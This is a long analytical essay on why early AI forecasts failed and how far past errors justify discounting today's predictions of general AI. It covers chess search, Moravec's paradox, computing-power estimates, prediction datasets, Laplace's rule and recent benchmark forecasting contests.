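The first-step fallacy did the most damage in chess, because some researchers thought the game involved every other part of intelligence. *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* (Ensmenger, 2011) quotes Simon's 1958 claim that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". From the mid-1960s, researchers called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general. The Computer History Museum traces the choice of chess to a philosophical tradition, going back to Aristotle, that ranked logic above bodily and social skill. Researchers who had always been good at mathematics may have found this ranking easy to accept.

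Chess is difficult for computers because the number of possible continuations grows so fast, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each, so looking one move ahead for each side means examining 35 × 35, or 1,225 positions. Looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining 35¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵. The IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s, did roughly 10,000 operations a second. Even with only one operation per position, far fewer than it would really have needed, it would have taken about 9,000 years to choose a move. According to Hsu (2013), Claude Shannon's 1950 chess paper assumed 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves by each side, and arrived at 10¹²⁰ variations for a whole game.

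A program can avoid most of this work without changing its answer. Suppose it has found that moving the bishop leaves the game level, whatever the opponent does. It then examines a queen move, and the first reply it checks wins the queen for nothing. It can skip the other 34 replies, because the queen move is already worse than the bishop move. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. It saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first, and a search ten moves deep then needs only about 2 × 35⁵ final positions, or 105 million. In the worst case it saves nothing, but good programs get fairly close to the minimum.

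In the best case, pruning cuts the work by a factor of about 26 million. Computers would have to double in speed nearly 25 times to match that, which would take 37 to 49 years if speeds double every 18 to 24 months. The first chess programmers did not have the idea of pruning. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta*, McCarthy later said that Turing, Shannon and several others had failed to notice it, although human players reason this way.

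Pruning alone could not have made the forecast of a computer chess champion by 1967 come true. At a more realistic thousand operations per position, an IBM 704 would still have needed four months per move to look ten moves deep, and each further move would have multiplied the work by about six. Most early programmers therefore tried to imitate people and examined only the moves that looked important. This approach was the more popular one until the 1970s, when faster processors allowed programs that searched every move to overtake it, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Deep Blue won with a much-refined version of a method that researchers knew in outline by the early 1960s, so the chess forecast failed mostly for lack of computing power.

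The belief that chess held the core of intelligence failed because the methods that worked for chess did not carry over to other problems. McCarthy pointed out that they were inadequate even for Go, a board game with many more possible moves. Forecasters therefore had little reason to expect them to work in law or medicine.

### What people find easy

Chess also misled researchers because people find it hard. In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is Moravec's paradox, which Minsky put as "easy things are hard". Moravec argued that evolution has had about a billion years to refine seeing and moving, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent and depends on those older abilities. People see and move so well that they do not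 notice how much work it takes.

The paradox explains both the delay and why forecasters misjudged it, while most accounts explain only the delay. Mitchell quotes Simon's view that everything interesting in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, the time it takes you to recognise your mother. A researcher who held that view would have left out the faster processes, which proved the hardest part of the problem, and would naturally have thought most of the problem was solved once a program could prove theorems.

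But knowing which problems were hard evidently did not help some early forecasters much in guessing when somebody would solve them. Good thought the small lizard was the main problem, and still guessed 1978. Shannon had doubts about pattern recognition in 1961, yet Mitchell quotes him from the same year as confidently expecting something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.

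The paradox now needs qualifying. Mitchell's examples of things people do without thinking are making sense of what they see, holding a conversation, and walking along a crowded pavement. Large learned models have become very good at conversation and much better at interpreting pictures. Machines' physical skills still lag, so the paradox is now a better reason to expect HLMI late than to expect general AI late.

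Researchers also misled themselves with the names they gave their programs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that they labelled parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then took these labels, which he called wishful mnemonics, as evidence of what the programs could do. He suggested that a researcher name a program's main loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. The General Problem Solver's name also overstated its abilities, as its early achievements included solving the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river.

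Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks with "reading comprehension" in their names covered a narrow part of that skill, and a system could often score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. Yet when a machine beat human scores on one of them, newspapers reported that computers were getting better than people at reading.

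Mitchell's fourth fallacy is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't need a body. Later events have given less support to Mitchell's objection to this idea than to the objections to the other three. Models trained largely on text, with no body, have reached a standard in mathematics and programming that few people can match. They may turn out to lack some kind of common sense that only a body can provide, but a forecaster who counted on that in 2021 would have expected slower progress than there has been.

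### Too little computing power

The rival explanation is that researchers could have had every idea they needed and still failed, because no computer of the time could have run the resulting program. Comparing the computers of 1957 with the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence, gives a rough idea of how large the shortage of computing power was.

The 704 could do up to about 12,000 additions a second, or roughly 10⁴, on numbers with a fractional part. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for the brain. One estimate assumes about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, about one signal a second through each, and ten operations to imitate each signal, which gives 10¹⁵ operations a second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given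 the right software. But his estimates by this kind of method ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he could not exclude far higher figures. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ came from comparing the retina with computer vision programs and scaling up to the whole brain.

If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second and an IBM 704 did 10⁴, the gap is a factor of 10¹¹. That is about 36.5 doublings, which take 55 years at 18 months each or 73 years at 24 months. The table shows when computers would have caught up, counting from 1957, for different estimates of the brain's speed.

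| Brain, operations per second | Doublings needed | Year at 18 months each | Year at 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 30 | 2002 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 33 | 2007 | 2023 |
| 10¹⁵ | 37 | 2012 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁷ | 43 | 2022 | 2043 |

The range is too wide to give a date for general AI, but it can still be used to judge Simon's forecast for 1980. Even at the faster rate, a large computer of 1980 would have done only about 400 million operations a second. The hardware would have been ready on time only if the brain needed 1/25,000 of the computing in the table's lowest estimate.

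Actual progress was close to the slower rate. In *AI*, a 1988 magazine column, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled a 1949 book in which Edmund Berkeley marvelled at computers that did 500 multiplications a second and imagined machines as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. In a 2025 commentary, Brooks calculated that a ten-cent processor is now about 100,000 times faster than those early machines, and that the computers that now take dictation and translate are another million times faster. Together, that is a factor of 10¹¹ again, or about 37 doublings in 76 years. Berkeley wrote sixteen years before Gordon Moore described the trend that made this possible, so he had no way to estimate when a machine would be able to work as a stenographer.

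One objection to the whole calculation is that a machine need not work like a brain. Deep Blue did not, and a program that does tax returns does not need the parts of the brain that control balance. Progress can also be slow even when computing power is plentiful. Brooks (2017) points out that for about thirty years biologists had known the full wiring of a small worm, with 302 neurons and 7,000 connections between them. Any cheap computer can store a network of that size, yet the project trying to simulate the worm was, by its own account, less than halfway there. The difficulty was that researchers did not know what each neuron does.

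### Reasons to promise

If the researchers knew how hard the problem was, their early dates need another explanation. Winston's 1982 remark that scarce funding had driven the field to exaggerate suggests one. When several groups apply for the same money, a group that promises a useful result in thirty years is likely to lose to one that promises it in ten, and next time everyone has to match the winner. The field can end up with dates that few of its members would defend in private. Competition can also favour early dates without any dishonesty, because funders can choose applicants who are sincerely optimistic.

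Machine translation fits this account well because it had the most money and a customer who badly wanted translations, as both sides in the Cold War had foreign texts to read. Dreyfus quotes Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary, blaming "over-zealous propagandists" and the wishful thinking of potential users.

Winston's account fits the forecasts of general AI less well. It implies that the boldest claims should come when money is short, but Simon and Minsky made theirs in the late 1950s and the 1960s, and for much of that time ARPA was funding the main laboratories generously and asking few questions. When funding tightened in the 1970s, researchers gave fewer dates, and later ones. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's judgement that they had learned to guard against the exaggerations of the 1960s. Winston's remark may therefore describe proposals and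 press interviews better than the published forecasts.

Short horizons would also have been an odd choice for tactical reasons. Gelernter's forecast for number theory was three years, so it could be checked while he was still working on the same problem. Someone forecasting cynically would have chosen a longer horizon, such as fifteen years. Simon was still defending his predictions in the 1990s, when no grant depended on them. Dreyfus, who had little sympathy for the researchers, thought that the expectations had come from them and not from impatient outsiders.

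Honest people also underestimate how long their own work will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy in the late 1970s. People planning a project imagine the steps going more or less as intended, and pay too little attention to how long similar projects have taken. In an experiment published in 1994, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students guessed 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, and actually took 56.

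Forecasts for machines that read print also came too early. In 1957 a translation researcher expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. Even Bar-Hillel, who collected failed forecasts and quoted this one in 1959, then passed on an estimate of five years for a reliable reader, the best estimate he knew. In 1963 Oettinger still expected automatic readers to cope only with very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

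The planning fallacy can account for only part of the error in forecasts of general AI. Students predicting when they would finish their theses overran by about two thirds, whereas Simon's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had allowed. Students know roughly what writing a thesis involves, but nobody in 1960 could have listed the steps to general AI, so there was no plan to be optimistic about. The first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success is a first step towards the final goal, explains the dates better.

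### What large learned models add

Large learned models give researchers at least one method that produces fairly general abilities, which makes it easier to judge whether early work lacked ideas or computing power. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that the main thing missing had been computing power. He saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but a more general method based on search or learning won once computers were fast enough. Sutton called the lesson bitter because the losing approach was more satisfying to work on.

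Dreyfus had noticed early signs of this in 1965. The Logic Theorist, Newell and Simon's first famous program, used human-style rules of thumb and proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program without such rules that proved all 52 in less than five minutes. Dreyfus remarked that in every comparison up to then, the programs without rules of thumb had done as well or better.

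A thought experiment also supports Sutton's view. If Simon had been given a complete description of GPT-3 in 1957, he still could not have trained it. OpenAI's paper put the computing needed at about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken a 704 roughly a trillion years, and the training text did not exist in machine-readable form. No idea available then or since would have produced such a model by 1980.

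Sutton's critics reply that faster computers would have been little use without new methods. The most important was backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights. To improve it, a programmer could change one weight slightly, run the network to see whether its error shrinks, and repeat this for every weight. Backpropagation works back from the error through the layers and calculates how to adjust all the weights at once, with about as much computation as three runs. In a network with a billion weights, that cuts the work by a factor of more than 300 million, or about 28 doublings. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody would have trained a large network one weight at a time, but it shows that the saving is of the same order as that from pruning in chess.

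The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translation, is the other standard example. Earlier language networks processed text one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Sutton could fairly answer that backpropagation and the Transformer are the kind of general methods he recommends, because both let researchers turn more computing into better results. The critics' examples are therefore consistent with his advice about what to work on, but they refute the stronger claim, which some readers take from the essay, that the field only had to wait for faster machines.

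If an idea was the last thing AI needed, results should have come soon after it, but if computing power was missing, an old idea should have started to work when the hardware arrived. Backpropagation was widely known for 26 years before neural networks began to overtake other methods around 2012, which suggests that hardware was missing. Mitchell also credits the huge collections of data that people had put on the web and improvements in training methods. GPT-3, however, appeared only three years after the Transformer, which is consistent with computers already being fast enough and a suitable design having been what was missing.

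A shortage of computing power also made good ideas hard to recognise. In 1962 Bernard Widrow of Stanford reported on a machine with six artificial neurons and 102 weights. Bad soldering and other faults kept a quarter of the weights from adapting, but the machine learned to work around them. Widrow looked forward to computers that people would teach in human language instead of programming. In his 1988 column Brooks treated this as typical hype and doubted that the latest neural networks would do much better. In 2025 he admitted that he had exaggerated Widrow's claim and that Widrow had been right about the direction. But he still thought the claim had been unwarranted at the time, since success took decades of work by thousands of people and over a billion times as many weights as Widrow planned for his next machine. In 1962, or even in 1988, a sensible observer had no good way to tell this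 idea from the ones that failed.

The shortage of computing power alone was enough to make the forecasts that named dates before 1980 fail. The shortage of ideas was probably enough too, since nobody yet had a good way to train a network with many layers. Most of the forecasters overlooked both shortages because they extrapolated from programs that had done well on small problems.

### What could still mislead forecasters

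Today's forecasters have much less reason to worry about the gap in raw computing power. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which matches the middle estimate for the brain. A shortage could return if better models need ever larger training runs and the money or electricity for them runs out. But forecasters can at least put numbers on chips, power stations and budgets, which Simon could not do for the hardware of 1980.

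Missing ideas are harder to allow for, since nobody can list them in advance. One possible missing idea is how to make machines learn on the job. Brooks notes that even current language models do not keep adapting from experience as Widrow's machine was meant to, and Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2025 that weak long-term memory was among the remaining gaps. Engineers may close such gaps by extending current methods. If they cannot, forecasts that extrapolate from benchmark scores will repeat the first-step fallacy, even with better data. However, today's forecasters have more direct evidence because they can observe models doing parts of many real jobs, while forecasters in 1960 were extrapolating from puzzles and theorems to all human work.

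The incentive to promise early dates is probably stronger now than it was for Simon. His salary did not depend on the date he predicted, whereas several people who now predict early dates run companies that raise money on the prospect of general AI. They also see unreleased systems and internal results, so they may be better informed as well as more tempted to exaggerate.

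## Whether past errors are a reason to discount today's forecasts

Many people infer from the failed forecasts of Simon, Good and Minsky that today's predicted dates for general AI are also too early. This follows only if past forecasts of general AI usually named dates that were too early, and whatever caused this still affects forecasters. If both are true, a reader should move today's dates later, by an amount that depends on how early the old ones were.

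Discounting today's forecasts because of past errors also assumes that today's forecasters have not already corrected for those errors, a condition that people who argue for the discount seldom mention. If a researcher privately expects general AI in 2035 but says 2045 because she remembers Simon's over-optimistic forecast, a reader who pushes the date back further corrects for the same error twice.

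### Ninety-five predictions

The best evidence for discounting today's forecasts is in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 predicted when a machine would have human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range and using his own judgement to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years".

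The predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied disagreed widely, often by fifty years. The most common choice was a date 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as coming from experts and 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had much the same spread of time horizons as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to add nothing, and that recent predictions could well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

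A date about twenty years away suits a forecaster, because it makes current work look important but is unlikely to be proved wrong before the forecaster retires. Another theory, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate. Fear of death doesn't explain the dates, because only 12 of them fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Some of those would have matched by chance, since a fifty-year-old who expects to live to eighty would match any date 25 to 35 years ahead.

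Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason, independent of their database, to expect forecasts of general AI to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats, when it can be broken into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone forecasting general AI is predicting a single event that has never happened, and may retire before the predicted date.

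General AI is harder to forecast if it needs new ideas. People can forecast grind, Armstrong and Sotala's term for progress that comes from a known amount of work, much better than they can forecast insight. Their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

This argument supports the premise that the causes of error persist, and it doesn't rely on the 95 predictions. It has weakened somewhat since 2012 because forecasters can now make predictions about next year's models and check whether they were right, though they still get no feedback on their predictions about general AI itself.

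### The spreadsheet error

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public database had a column for how each forecaster had reached the date, but none for whether the forecaster was an expert. One possible entry for the method was "expert authority", and exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the database.

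The label "expert" covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Darrach, a journalist at *Life*, therefore counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups, so it is not surprising that the groups made similar predictions.

Armstrong then compared the forecasters by occupation again, and Grace published his figures. The table below shows his figures beside the median dates in *Group Differences in AI Predictions* by AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's correction.

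| Group | Named a date 10–25 years ahead | Named a date over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

People who work on general AI named dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. They may know more about it, but people who think general AI is a century away are also unlikely to choose it as a career. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but the second is a reason to discount this group's dates more than those of AI researchers in general.

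The test of the Maes-Garreau law did not use the faulty column, so its result still holds, as does the finding that forecasters disagree widely. The cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead also remains when all 95 predictions are taken together, since 34 of them (36%) fall in that range. But Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse once divided into groups, and the "others" group showed no preference for that range.

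### Where the predictions came from

The cluster would be more worrying if it came from many people thinking independently over sixty years. AI Impacts cleaned the database, cutting the 95 predictions to 65 and leaving the median date at 2030 (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made 5 of the 46, and a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s made 18. The other 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

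Kruel's interviewees were varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But Kruel asked them roughly the same questions within about two years, so their answers are closer to a single survey than to a pattern across decades. AI Impacts, in its list of surveys, gives their median date as 2035, which was 23 or 24 years ahead. These interviews may therefore account for much of the cluster.

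The people who built the database may also have found mostly forecasters they already knew. They were contractors working with MIRI, which had created the website that published most of the interviews. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, belonged to the circle of 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that people in the machine-learning community might have found a rather different set of forecasts, and he draws no strong conclusion from the distribution.

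The early forecasts gave dates that were too early, no matter who collected them. But the cluster is weak evidence that forecasters in general keep predicting that general AI is twenty years away.

### Why only early dates can have failed

All 15 of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could score had failed by naming too early a date. No other result was possible, because until general AI arrives, a forecast can fail only in that way. Nobody can yet score the forecasts that name later dates, so the data are what statisticians call censored.

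Suppose that general AI will arrive in 2040, and that a hundred forecasters have each named a date, spread evenly from 1990 to 2090. As a group they are perfectly calibrated, because half the dates are too early and half too late. Yet an observer in 2026 would find that about 36 of the dates had passed, all of them too early, and would conclude that the forecasters were far too optimistic. The 15 forecasts that had failed by 2012 are also less independent than they look, because they were all wrong for the same reason, that nobody had built general AI by then.

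The way to deal with censoring is to look at everyone who was asked, including those whose dates lie ahead. Michie's 1972 survey allows this. As 27% of its respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years and another 32% within 20 to 50 years, the median lies between 1992 and 2022. Going from 27% to 50% uses up 23 of the 32 percentage points in that interval. If the answers were evenly spread across its 30 years, the median horizon was

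20 + 30 × 23/32 ≈ 42 years,

which gives a date of about 2014. The calculation doesn't depend on what the 42% who answered "more than 50 years" had in mind, because they were fewer than half. The even spread is only an assumption, though, and Grace's median of 2022 is right if the people in the middle group all meant 50 years exactly.

If general AI had not arrived by 2026, the typical respondent, who expected it in 42 years, was wrong by at least about 12 years. Simon's 1960 forecast of 20 years was wrong by at least 46 years, and Good's 1962 forecast of 16 years by at least 48. Each error grows by a year for every further year without general AI.

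The size of the discount depends heavily on which past forecast is used. By 2026, the time since Simon's forecast was 3.3 times what he had allowed, and the time since the survey was 1.3 times its median horizon. Multiplying a ten-year forecast made today by these ratios gives 33 years and 13 years, respectively.

The larger correction is probably better for public statements by well-known people, and the smaller one for surveys, which also reach cautious researchers who rarely published dates. AI Impacts (2015) found that the six earliest public predictions in its data were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance one time in 64. That calculation assumes the predictions were independent, which is doubtful in so small a field. The much larger survey shows no such optimism. Some recent surveys have also tested for the bias directly. *Thousands of AI Authors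 on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and checked whether those who answered differed from those who didn't.

### Whether the date keeps receding

A common joke is that general AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. If forecasters had all predicted the same correct date, the predicted wait would have shortened by a year every year. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait, so later forecasters did not expect a shorter wait. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the period.

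Surveys do not support the figure of twenty years. In the list from AI Impacts, the median forecast was 80 years in a 2005 survey of technology experts, more than 50 at a 2006 conference on AI, and 31 at a 2009 conference on general AI. The fall from 80 to 31 probably reflects who was surveyed rather than a trend, and several of these groups likely included a disproportionate number of optimists.

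But the surveys also give some reason to discount today's forecasts. In 1972 the median respondent expected to wait about 42 years. In 2016, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI researchers gave a date of 2058, which was also 42 years away, so the expected date had moved back by about 44 years in 44 years. In 2019 a new sample gave 2060, while people who had also been surveyed in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

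Forecasts moved later between the 1972 and 2016 surveys partly because the question changed. The 1972 survey asked about adult human-level intelligence, whereas the 2016 survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a stricter standard. Researchers have since moved their dates earlier again. The surveys still support a modest discount on today's forecasts, and they are better evidence for one than the famous failed forecasts because they include cautious people.

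An alternative to discounting today's forecasts is to check the forecasters' arguments. Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed in the 1960s. He thinks that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the question, mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't be sure, because he knows how the forecasts turned out.

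### Laplace's rule

One can also ignore the forecasters and consider only how long researchers have tried without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession for such cases, and illustrated it with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applying it to general AI means assuming that researchers have the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding each year, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start.

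Each year of failure then makes high values of *p* less plausible. If *p* were one half, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in a thousand. After *n* failures, the weight on each value of *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average value of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2).

Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, there had been 70 years of failure by 2026, unless one thinks that general AI had already arrived. The chance of success in the next year is therefore 1 in 72, or 1.4%. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year falls to 1 in 73, and so on. The chance of ten more failures is

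71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%,

because all the numbers in between cancel. That leaves a chance of about 12% that general AI arrives within ten years. The chance does not reach 50% until 2097.

The rule's main fault is that its starting estimate is too high. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Applied in 1956, it would have given a more optimistic forecast than Simon's. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes this criticism and adds that the high starting estimate always leaves later estimates somewhat too high. The remedy is to estimate the first-year chance by looking at other ambitious research projects.

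Davidson did this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central figure. In the simplest version, if the first-year chance is 1/*N*, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). With 70 failures, this gives the following results.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance within ten years |
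|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |

The pessimism in the lower rows comes mostly from starting in 1956 with the view that the problem was very hard. The 70 years of failure since then add little to it. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, those failures reduce the yearly chance by only about a fifth. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against general AI arriving by 2036.

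The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of success in the first ten years from 91% to 99%. After 70 years without success, the unit hardly matters, since the chance for the next ten years is 12.5% counting in months and 12.3% counting in years. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* works out a version without this defect.

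The starting date matters much more. Davidson also considers starting the count in 2000, roughly when researchers could first afford as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use. That leaves only 26 years of failure to count, and the chance for the next ten years under Laplace's rule rises to 27%. If general AI was impossible on the computers of 1970, the failure to build it then is weak evidence about the chances now.

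### Counting effort instead of years

Years are also a poor measure of how hard people have tried. In the calculation so far, 1960, when a few small groups were working on AI, counts for as much as 2025. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with two other kinds of trial, a 1% increase in the total years that all AI researchers have worked and a 1% increase in the most computing anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

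Measuring increases in research effort as percentages suits the problem because nobody knows even roughly how much effort general AI needs. Doubling the effort from a thousand researcher-years to two thousand then counts as much as doubling it from a million to two million. If total effort grows at a steady percentage rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and if it grows faster, each year contains more.

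Davidson set the chances for the researcher version by assuming that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, should get the same forecast as under calendar years. He preferred a growth rate of about 11% a year for AI, so its trials came faster and its chance of success rose.

Computing has grown far more quickly. Its price fell by a factor of about 10¹¹ between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall by a further factor of 100 by 2036. He also expected developers to spend more than the roughly $4.6 million of computing used to train GPT-3, and assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. Averaging several methods, he got an 11% chance of general AI by 2036 if the figure was $100 million and 20% if it was $100 billion. The $100 million assumption is already out of date, since OpenAI's chief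 executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train.

The table shows Davidson's estimates, as of the end of 2020, of the chance of general AI by 2036. The columns differ in the assumed chance of success at the start, and the last column also starts the count in 2000.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
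| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson weighted the different versions, allowed for the possibility that general AI is impossible, and settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. His definition of general AI is stricter than the one used here, because it requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and for no more money.

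A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online guide to the report, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and called the framework "useless". Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of identical trials, but argues that his results depend on the numbers he put in, not on this assumption. When he modelled general AI as ten sequential steps, the yearly chance of success after 50 years was within a factor of about two of the simpler model's.

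More seriously, as Davidson acknowledges, his method leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to general AI. In 2026 that includes everything large language models can do. His figures are therefore a starting point, which someone who knows about current systems should revise. They are still useful for judging the argument from past failure. Seventy years without success do not justify giving general AI a 50% chance within ten years, or a chance well below 1%, so anyone who gives either figure has to support it with evidence from current systems.

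### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides would first have to agree on a test for general AI. If the early 2030s pass without a system that meets it, and the groups whose median dates were 2031 and 2033 start forecasting 2050, opponents of discounting should concede. Those who want a discount should concede if general AI arrives around those groups' original dates. If it arrives around 2051, the AI researchers outside those groups will have been about right, and discounting everyone's forecasts equally will have been a mistake.

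Armstrong and Sotala recommend scoring forecasts of steps on the way to general AI, which can be checked sooner and show whether a forecaster has any skill. If the dates are only a few years away, these forecasts also avoid most of the censoring problem, because a milestone can arrive earlier than expected as well as later. A discount is justified if such forecasts usually turn out too early, since that means the old bias persists, but if milestones keep arriving sooner than predicted, readers should consider moving forecast dates earlier.

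A sceptic could reasonably reply that forecasting benchmark scores and forecasting general AI are different skills, and that assuming otherwise would be another first-step fallacy. The strongest evidence against this objection would come from milestones in real work, such as a model completing, without help, a research project that takes a person several months.

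## How forecasts made since 2016 have turned out

The dates given in many AI forecasts made since 2016 have now passed. Forecasts of test scores generally named dates that were too late, the opposite of Simon's error, but most forecasts that a machine would soon take over a particular job still named dates that were too early. Most of the dates forecast for general AI are still in the future, though forecasters have revised them often.

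### Test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of maths competition problems, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's review of the contest, *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic.

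The 50.3% came from a Google model whose results appeared on the day the forecasts came due. If they had appeared a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate. But the score was far outside the ranges the forecasters had considered likely. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a prediction about 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by that year.

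Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, also rose faster than the forecasters expected, reaching 68% instead of the predicted 57%. Progress was slower than expected on the one robustness benchmark, which tested whether a system could recognise pictures altered to fool it.

Steinhardt entered his own predictions for the following year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that both results were near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He seems to have learned from quick feedback, which forecasters of benchmark scores get and forecasters of general AI lack.

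Other experts continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

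The apparent five-year error may overstate how wrong the experts were, because the benchmark's problems change every few months and the institute warns that scores on later sets may be lower. The set was also small. A reader commented that it had 15 hard problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts were too cautious by about three problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

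People who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
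| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
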